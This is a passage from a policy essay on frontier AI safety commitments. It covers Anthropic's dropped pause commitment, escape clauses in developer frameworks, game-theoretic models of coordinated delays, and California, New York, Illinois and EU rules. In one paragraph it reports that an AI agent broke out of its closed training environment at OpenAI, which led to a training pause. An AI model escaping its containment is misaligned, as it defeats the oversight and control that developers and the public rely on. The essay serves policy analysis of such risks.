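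Williams and Freund also worried that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger while defending a release will cause less of a stir than breaking a pause commitment would have, and that other developers may weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have bound itself to more, for example by promising a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or by requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. In their view, these commitments would burden the company relatively little. The commitments would also be easy to check and entirely within the company's power, so Karnofsky's argument does not seem to count against them.

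### Who decides what is achievable

At present the developer decides what it can deliver. Karnofsky says that for each goal in the Roadmap, Anthropic asked who would have to do the work, whether they thought they could, and in what circumstances the company might regret the commitment. These are sensible questions for a manager, but they also let the people who would have to meet a target help decide how demanding it should be. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the company's decisions to release models, where it promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

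Karnofsky replies that outsiders can compare what companies publish. The policy doesn't require a Roadmap to be good, but if Anthropic's is, other companies will come under pressure to match it. He concedes that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

The Roadmap's first eight months give outsiders a fair amount of evidence for comparing Anthropic's promises with its actions. Anthropic pledges to try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't achieve it, and it logs changes to the Roadmap along with its reasons. It moved the deadline for the first phase of its experimental security projects from May to September to work on more basic security first. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the phase's aims, but had built prototypes without focusing on the physical security to go with them. It also retired a goal on making Claude follow its constitution,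 the document that describes how the model should behave, and acknowledged that it had tested its arguments for the model's alignment less extensively than it intended.

In each entry, the company gives a plausible reason based on its priorities or what it has learned, and does not say that it simply failed. Outsiders have no good way to tell a change of priorities from a failure to execute, so the pledge is hard to check.

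The log also shows how uncertain judgements of feasibility are. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it was planning to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future, which is a narrower aim but a noticeable change of tone. On 6 October, Anthropic finished its automated system for attacking its own safeguards, which its *Previous goals* lists with a target date of January 2027. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons the company ran. Its early completion may reflect good work, faster AI or a target that wasn't very ambitious.

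Achievability also depends on what a developer is willing to give up. Some safeguards are beyond any one company for now. RAND says its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Karnofsky objects to the strictest security mainly because it seems incompatible with being "a high-velocity AI development company". He allows that a long pause might make it possible, so he calls it unachievable only because he assumes the company will keep up its pace.

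He defends that assumption by arguing that if Anthropic gave its business needs almost no weight compared with reducing risk, it would not stay competitive and other developers would not copy its practices. That may be true, but it is an argument about what a safeguard is worth. A developer that calls a safeguard unachievable when it means "too expensive" hides the judgement that outsiders most need to examine. It would help if the company had to say how much money and delay it had considered before ruling out a safeguard.

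Mowshowitz expects companies to invest too little once they no longer risk having to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that public goals can help, but that the fear of missing them is a weaker incentive. Karnofsky agrees that the threat is weaker and hopes clearer goals will make up for it. He doubts that the old policy ever made staff sacrifice everything else for safety. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, and he calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will work as well.

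### Whether such a policy could ever require a pause

If a company bases its safety targets on what it can do while it keeps building models, those targets will never require it to stop. When a safeguard is too hard, the company will commit to an easier one instead. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off alarms.

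Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in various future circumstances, and has written a private document about what they might be. He won't turn the document into a commitment because so much depends on the political situation and on what evidence the company could show. Habryka asked him to publish it, which seems reasonable even if its conditions bound nobody. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

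Anthropic has since used that freedom, at least in part. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as its chief executive had announced in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says that the industry needs to slow down and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

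So a company can drop its pause commitment and still hold back a product. This is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would release whatever it built, though withholding models from general release is a smaller step than the halt to training in the old policy. Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt its own interests by doing so. The pause was announced only a few days ago, so it can't yet meet that test. Anthropic also chose to pause and can choose when to resume, so anyone grading it has to assess its leaders' judgement more than the text of its framework.

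## The view that demanding commitments should depend on what rivals do

A pause hurts a developer most when its competitors carry on. If a developer, Alder, holds back a finished model and its rival, Birch, doesn't, Birch gets the customers and probably some of Alder's researchers. If both hold back, Alder loses much less. So Alder could add an escape clause to its demanding promise, and wait for adequate safeguards unless a rival goes ahead without them. The hope is that a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't make it wait while a less careful rival goes ahead.

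METR explained the need for such clauses in 2023, when it worried that safety frameworks could increase risk if careful developers slowed down while careless ones kept going. But a company may be able to use a clause that protects it from every disadvantage to excuse almost anything, so the wording matters a lot.

### Five versions of the clause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the narrowest version of this view. Anthropic could imagine loosening its commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI would help with the defence. A rival company in California with poor security would not have met these conditions.

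A week later, METR published its suggestion for a clause that would let a developer continue if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. METR also wanted it to keep pressing governments for limits that would bind every developer, including itself. Few chief executives would want to sign such a statement, so the requirement should discourage casual use of the clause.

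Anthropic's second policy, from October 2024, put the clause in a footnote and made it much easier to use. Anthropic could now invoke it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger.

OpenAI added its clause to its framework in April 2025. Before using the clause, OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its requirements in that area of capability if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's trigger is stricter than the one in Anthropic's second policy because a rival that is only on course to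 cross the threshold doesn't count.

| Text | Who decides | On what evidence | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Anthropic, after consulting governments | A clearly bad actor is close to causing a global catastrophe, and AI would help the defence | The case for loosening, in public as far as possible |
| METR's suggestion (2023) | The developer | Its belief that rivals pose an unacceptable risk and that other remedies have failed | To staff, board and state authorities: that it is using the clause and is no longer scaling safely |
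| Anthropic's second policy (2024) | Anthropic | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | The overall risk from AI, its own models included, with a case to the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | That it has made the change, with information showing that it still protects more than the rival |
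| Anthropic's version 3 (2026) | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust too, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | For a duty to delay: clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals have contained the risk | If it relies on the comparison: how rivals compare, how this affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get regulation |

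In every version, the developer itself assesses its rivals. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group and can decide without it. The people under the most commercial pressure therefore decide whether a competitor's carelessness justifies giving in to it.

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. When its advisory group judges whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, the factors it considers include the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other companies protect their models. A rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient, and OpenAI would have no adjustment to announce.

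Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy applied the strict rule unless something went wrong elsewhere. Version 3, from February 2026, reverses that structure. Having dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it thinks it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

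That leaves out the case most people worry about, in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. In that situation version 3 gives it no duty to delay, whereas under the second policy a company that couldn't tell what its rivals were doing had no grounds for lowering its safeguards.

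### When it pays to wait

A small game shows why a developer might want a clause like this. Alder and Birch each have a dangerous model and must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to delay it. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for Alder, counting both profit and safety. Birch's are the same with the names swapped.

| | Birch delays | Birch proceeds |
|---|---|---|
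| **Alder delays** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder proceeds** | 3 | 2 |

Alder's best outcome is for both it and Birch to delay, so it would delay if it were sure that Birch would too. But suppose Alder thinks the chance that Birch will delay is *p*. On average, delaying is worth 4*p* to Alder, and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Delaying is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds.

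If Alder is 60% confident that Birch will delay, delaying is worth 2.4 and proceeding 2.6, so Alder proceeds. If Birch is just as well-meaning and just as unsure of Alder, both proceed and get 2 each, although both wanted the outcome worth 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A credible public promise to delay if the other does can be enough to get both to delay, because each side lacks only confidence in the other.

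If being alone on the market is worth more, so that the payoff for proceeding alone rises from 3 to 5, then proceeding is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Delay would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Alder does better by proceeding whatever Birch does, getting 5 instead of 4 if Birch waits and 2 instead of 0 if Birch doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer a joint delay to a race, but Alder would gain by proceeding even if it were certain that Birch would keep its promise to wait.

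An escape clause can help even here if each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose both adopt a conditional promise, and a developer that secretly proceeds has some chance of being caught while there is still time for the other to restart, so that they end up with 2 each. A cheat no longer gets 5 for certain, and an honest developer is less likely to end up with 0. Working the sums again gives the confidence Alder needs in Birch before delay is the better choice:

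| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If proceeding alone pays 3 | If proceeding alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | Delay is never better |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

In the harsher game, no amount of trust is enough unless the chance of detection is above one third. With good detection, the two games look almost alike, and Alder can accept a partner it thinks will probably cheat. If Alder has no way to detect cheating, the value of a conditional promise depends almost entirely on how much it trusts Birch's management.

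### Promises with penalties

Developers could agree to punish anyone who breaks a promise, rather than rely on the other side to restart. In the harsher game, a penalty greater than 1 would bring the payoff for cheating below 4, so a developer would do better to delay when its rival delays.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2022) models developers racing to be first with a powerful technology. They can take safety precautions, which slow them down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. The model is evolutionary. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads over time.

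When the risk is high enough, developers take precautions out of self-interest. When it is intermediate, more and more developers skip precautions, even though everyone would do better if they all took them. When it is low, society benefits from speed. A regulator who punishes every unsafe developer helps when the risk is intermediate but holds back useful work when it is low. This is a serious drawback because perhaps nobody knows at the start of a race how high the risk is.

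Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, and punished only those who made the agreement and broke it. Whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties, this approach led to socially beneficial results across the short races they modelled. Developers could still move fast where the danger was low, because the agreement was voluntary.

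The result is encouraging for voluntary commitments, but the commitments in the model bind developers more tightly than safety frameworks do. A developer in the model can't rewrite its agreement just before it falls due. The model also requires someone who can establish that a developer acted unsafely and impose a penalty large enough to matter. The 2023 and 2024 clauses call for explanations and lobbying from a developer, which are weak penalties at best, and they apply to a company that openly uses its exit, not to one that cheats.

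### Seeing what a rival does

To tell whether Birch is delaying, someone can check whether it has released a model. It is much harder to find out whether Birch is training one, using it inside the company, or protecting its weights. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes that Anthropic publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A competitor would learn more from these figures about whether Anthropic was slowing down than from any promise.

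Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei reports that this has begun, and that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. If OpenAI had such evaluators too, each company could in principle learn whether the other was delaying, without either revealing its secrets. If only Anthropic has them, only its rivals get that reassurance.

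*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, also needs a trusted observer. Under its scheme, when one frontier developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous model, that developer pauses, the others are told and stop related work, and they resume only when certain safety conditions are met. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of all the companies involved. That would solve much of the detection problem, but competitors who agree to hold back products may run into antitrust law.

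Verification could also make the safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry protect their most capable models against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or countries inside such a regime wouldn't have to protect their model weights from each other. A security commitment that looks unaffordable for a developer acting alone might therefore be more realistic for a group.

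In the game, Alder has to guess what Birch will do, but Alder may also be able to influence it. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's success, and the approach probably works better for a popular internal policy than for a year without revenue. But if going first does lead rivals to follow, a developer that always waits for them gives up a good way of persuading them.

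### The weakest developer sets the standard

Suppose a company called Cedar releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards. Alder and Birch each have a clause that lets them respond by lowering their own safeguards to just above Cedar's. In explaining version 3, Anthropic warned that if careful developers paused alone, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace". Escape clauses like these also let the developer with the weakest protections determine how far the others can lower their safeguards.

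The clauses usually rest on marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others already impose. Say Cedar's model has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and five companies that are more careful would each add 2 in 10,000 by relaxing their safeguards. Each can truthfully say that it would add little risk compared with Cedar. If all five relax their safeguards for that reason, they double the total risk. OpenAI's condition that it must not meaningfully increase the overall risk doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI assesses only the risk that it adds itself.

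A group of developers could avoid the problem by asking what would happen if everyone in Alder's position relaxed at the same time, but none of the five clauses requires this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers. This acknowledgment gives the public a more honest picture but doesn't stop the release.

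Defenders of escape clauses can reply that companies would probably rewrite a promise without one in the same circumstances. A company that uses its escape clause must at least make a disputable claim about a rival, whereas a company that amends its policy can give any reason it likes. This is a fair defence of a narrow clause, such as the one in Anthropic's first policy. It is a much weaker defence of a clause that any careless competitor can trigger, because a large industry will usually have such a competitor.

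### Whether developers want to wait at all

Karnofsky raises a more basic objection, that the situation isn't a coordination problem. This is compatible with the policy he helped to write, even though Anthropic says that "a collective action problem" drove the change. In a coordination problem such as the stag hunt, developers want to delay together and only need to be sure that the others will. The prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem that such reassurance doesn't solve.

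Both versions of the game assume that a joint delay is the best shared outcome, worth 4 to each developer, and the disagreement may extend to that assumption. Karnofsky isn't convinced of it, and other developers may think there is little risk to begin with. If Birch values a joint delay at only 1, and the other payoffs are those of the gentler game, it will proceed whatever Alder does. Assurances from Alder won't change that, and an agreement to wait for each other will never come into force.

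This is plausible for some developers, but by the autumn of 2026 it was harder to claim of the two leading ones. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models so that work on risk can keep up. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published ten days later, called for common measurements to make collective action easier. A chief executive can call for a joint delay without meaning to join one, but these statements are at least what one would expect from people who think 4 is available and don't trust each other enough to reach it.

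Both companies have also delayed without waiting for an agreement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's latest delay affects training as well as release, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). It will last six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A developer can evidently survive delaying alone for a few weeks. A series of short delays would also let each company see whether the other follows before it risks a longer one.

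### The proposal for shared limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. As Constantin reports, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

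OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to tell when a model has reached a limit. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model predicts the next word or word fragment about as well as if it were picking between ten equally likely ones. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published the company's own scores. In a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki concedes that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as one of several measures. A METR employee he quotes wasn't sure it was right for pacing development, but preferred it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently.

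Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His figures are for pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave well. A developer could therefore keep its loss at the agreed limit and still make its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning.

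So within two weeks the companies had exchanged information that each would normally keep from the other, which the escape clauses had never led them to do, but they had not agreed on a commitment. OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It was also unclear whether a developer would be bound before its rivals signed up. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually, but then the first to adopt it would be delaying alone. If they wait for each other instead, somebody has to confirm that the others have joined, and a score that each company calculates for itself won't be enough.

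## The view that commitments need legal force

The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed would need someone to check that every developer respected them and to penalise any that didn't. People who want commitments to have legal force think only a government can do this reliably. If a law requires the same safeguards from both Alder and Birch, Alder doesn't lose customers to Birch by adopting them, and neither company can repeal the law when it becomes inconvenient.

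Paul Christiano supported company safety policies in 2023 but didn't think they could replace regulation. He expected that some developers would never adopt them and that nobody would properly oversee those that did. He also thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk.

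Anthropic's later reasons for dropping its pause commitment fit this argument. Williams and Freund replied in their GovAI analysis that a company worried about falling behind less careful rivals should be pushing harder for strong regulation than Anthropic seemed to be, though they acknowledged that the political climate made this difficult.

Christiano suggested that governments might require extra safeguards before a developer trained a larger model, or limit how fast the computing power used for the largest models could grow. American states have mostly told developers to write their own frameworks and follow them instead.

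### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased model weights. A large developer that breaks the commitments in its framework now also breaks the law.

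California's law does little to stop a developer from relaxing its framework. After making a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter, because the company promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. On a plain reading of the law, Alder could replace "states" with "criminal groups" on Monday, release its model on Tuesday, and publish the new framework and its justification three weeks later.

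Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law creates no inspectorate, so the Attorney General depends heavily on what companies publish and what their employees report. Before each major release, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. This gives some legal backing to Greenblatt's hope that written policies would help whistleblowers.

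New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains the same duty to comply and 30-day rule, but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of serious incidents and can write rules to implement the law.

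Both states considered tougher laws. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California law*, New York originally set the penalties at $10 million and $30 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

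New York also dropped a clause that would have made promises easier to enforce. An earlier State Senate bill called for developers to write their requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. Without such a clause, a developer can protect itself by writing vague requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill itself imposed broad duties on companies "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law dealt with her objection by following California's more closely.

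Illinois brought back the audit in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must follow a published framework from January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material deviation from the law's requirements, and assesses whether the senior staff responsible have enough power to do their jobs. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as having "no analog" in the other two states. The audit should catch a developer that ignores its framework, but a developer that follows an undemanding one would pass.

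The European Union's Code of Practice goes further in what it requires of developers. Signing is optional, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts the text as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs agrees to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level of danger. If it judges a model's risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It can revise the framework, but it must explain how and why, and the new version must still be state of the art.

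That last condition limits relaxation in a way the American laws don't. But its strength depends on what the industry does. If every leading developer promises less, the state of the art may be hard to distinguish from the new, lower standard. The developer is also the first to judge what risk is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge its conclusions, and since August 2026 has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

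| Text | Must a developer follow its own framework? | How may it change the framework? | Maximum penalty | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General and a new state office |
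| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2028 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney General and a yearly independent auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs | Explain each change and remain state of the art | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### A fine and a six-week delay

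A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer under the state laws, takes in about $1.4 million a day. At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of the maximum Californian fine in less than a day, and a company with a hundred times the revenue does so in about ten minutes.

This exaggerates what a delay costs, because a developer that holds back a new model can keep selling its old ones. Suppose a six-week delay, the length Anthropic recently chose, reduces sales by 5% while it lasts. The smaller company would lose about $2.9 million and the larger one nearly $290 million. A $1 million fine would give the larger company little reason to wait.

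The fine could be much bigger if a court counted every day of a breach as a separate violation, which the state laws neither require nor rule out. Over six weeks, New York's penalties would then reach $124 million. That might ruin the smaller company, while the larger one would still save money by going ahead. The maximum European fine for the larger company would be $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh that saving if its managers thought the Commission was likely to impose it.

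Managers also have reasons to obey a law when the fine for breaking it is small. A lawsuit can make internal documents public, and a company's lawyers will probably object to a release that plainly violates its framework. Customers and investors may take a court's finding more seriously than a complaint on LessWrong. These pressures could well matter more than the fine, but they work best when the framework is clear enough for someone to prove a violation.

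### How enforcement can reward modest promises

SB 53 requires developers to keep their promises but doesn't set how demanding those promises must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill doesn't "prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

This gives Alder an awkward choice. Suppose security against attacks by states would cost it $2 billion, and an attorney general would discover and prove a breach half the time. The numbers are invented, apart from the $1 million fine. Leaving aside reputation and lost sales, the average cost of each course would be as follows.

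| Alder's choice | With a fine of $1 million | With a fine of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Promise the security and build it | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Promise it and breach the promise | $0.5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Promise it and relax the promise in time | Nothing | Nothing |
| Never promise it | Nothing | Nothing |

With the small fine, Alder saves money by breaching its promise. With the large one, keeping the promise is better for Alder than breaching it, but relaxing it or never making it is better still. A larger fine makes a developer more likely to keep the promises it has made, but also gives it a stronger reason to promise less.

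Birch, which promised security only against criminal groups, faces much less legal risk from an attorney general. The law therefore holds the company that promised more to a stricter standard. A rule like this doesn't solve the competition problem that led people to want legislation, and may make it worse for a careful company.

But a developer with a thin framework may damage its reputation and lose recruits or customers, or provoke legislators into passing a stricter law. Publication at least lets people see that Birch has promised less. These benefits probably outweigh the legal risk for some companies but not others, so it helps to look at what companies have put in their legal documents.

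### Separate documents for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It aims to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, and OpenAI designates it as the framework that California requires. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

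In biology, the upper two tiers of the legal document closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the voluntary one, but the promises attached to them differ. In the legal document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier or repeat the voluntary promise to halt development at the Critical level. Most of the process in the legal document applies only to models OpenAI has released outside the company.

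An attorney general who wanted to prove a breach might therefore have to argue about what was appropriate or acceptable. Other parts of the document also leave OpenAI discretion. It says it "may" consult outside experts, and it gives itself the full 30 days to publish changes.

The legal document is broader in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three capabilities the Preparedness Framework tracks, although OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no measurable tiers for it. It also describes some concrete security measures that an auditor could check, such as encrypting unreleased model weights and requiring several people to approve access to them. For European purposes, the document is only a public summary of a fuller framework, which may contain more specific promises.

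So OpenAI put its more modest promises in the document that California can enforce, as one would expect from the incentive, but that doesn't prove the incentive was the reason. A company that must satisfy several laws with different definitions could sensibly want a separate document for them, and OpenAI didn't withdraw its stricter promises when it published the enforceable one.

Anthropic also keeps its legal duties separate from its voluntary policy. Williams and Freund mention in a footnote that it had recently published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was part of the voluntary policy, which makes it harder to blame the law for that decision. Karnofsky had also begun pushing for the change about seven months before California enacted SB 53.

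Even if the laws haven't caused companies to weaken their voluntary frameworks, they may do little to strengthen them, because the compliance documents are separate. If Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late today, as it did in 2024, California's duty to comply would clearly apply only if the timetable also appeared in the compliance document. Companies may be no more likely than before to keep promises that appear only in a voluntary framework.

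A prosecutor might still be able to use the voluntary text. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue that the Preparedness Framework fits this description whatever OpenAI calls it. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Alder falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, it could be liable for the claim even if breaking the policy was legal. But it could avoid that liability by admitting the breach or by relaxing the policy first.

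Developers have supported these laws, which is reassuring or worrying depending on their reasons. The Californian committee lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard. A careful company has good reason to want the law to cover its rivals, but it may also prefer a law that lets it choose its own promises.

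### A legal minimum

Legislators could remove much of the incentive to promise little by setting a legal minimum. If the law required security against attacks by states, Alder could no longer avoid the fine by relaxing its promise or never making one. With a fine of $5 billion, both Alder and Birch would build the security or stop developing models that needed it. This is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because Alder wouldn't have to give up its business to a rival with a weaker framework.

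It is hard to decide what the legal minimum should contain. If Anthropic couldn't determine from its large trial how high the biological risk was, a legislature will struggle to say how much protection is enough. And if a legislature had written Anthropic's original list of ASL-3 security measures into law, every developer might have had to keep following it after Anthropic had reconsidered it, until the legislature amended the law.

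Avoiding this problem takes a lot of work, as Europe's attempt shows. The Code requires state-of-the-art practice so that the standard can change as the science advances, and its drafters recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. According to the Future of Life Institute page, they also wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to hire leading technical experts at well above normal government pay. Without such experts, a regulator would have to rely on the companies to tell it what was possible.

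One reader of Christiano's essay argued that companies had invented their own kind of risk management while ignoring established practices elsewhere, and that governments would give the public a false sense of safety by enforcing it. The state laws are open to this criticism because they let developers choose the method. But the objection is to copying the companies' frameworks into law, and it supports a minimum standard written by someone else.

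A government could also require some obvious safeguards without knowing which ones are best. A law could begin by requiring developers to filter out requests for help with weapons and to secure their models against criminal groups. Neither measure would satisfy people who think states will steal the models, but together they would stop a company like Cedar from releasing a dangerous model with hardly any protection. Christiano's suggested limit on the growth of computing power would require even less knowledge of safeguards, although it would slow the development of safe models as well as dangerous ones.

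Legislators could also regulate how companies make and change promises. They could require six months' notice before a developer weakens its framework, and restore New York's rule that outsiders must be able to tell whether a developer has followed its framework. These rules would work whatever safeguards turn out to be best. But because they make promises harder to escape, they would discourage ambitious ones unless the law also required some minimum.

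A legal minimum in one state can't protect a developer from every rival. New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and California's gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Christiano expected that governments would eventually need to coordinate internationally. Until they do, a strict national law leaves a country's developers exposed to foreign competitors, much as a strict promise exposes Alder to Birch.

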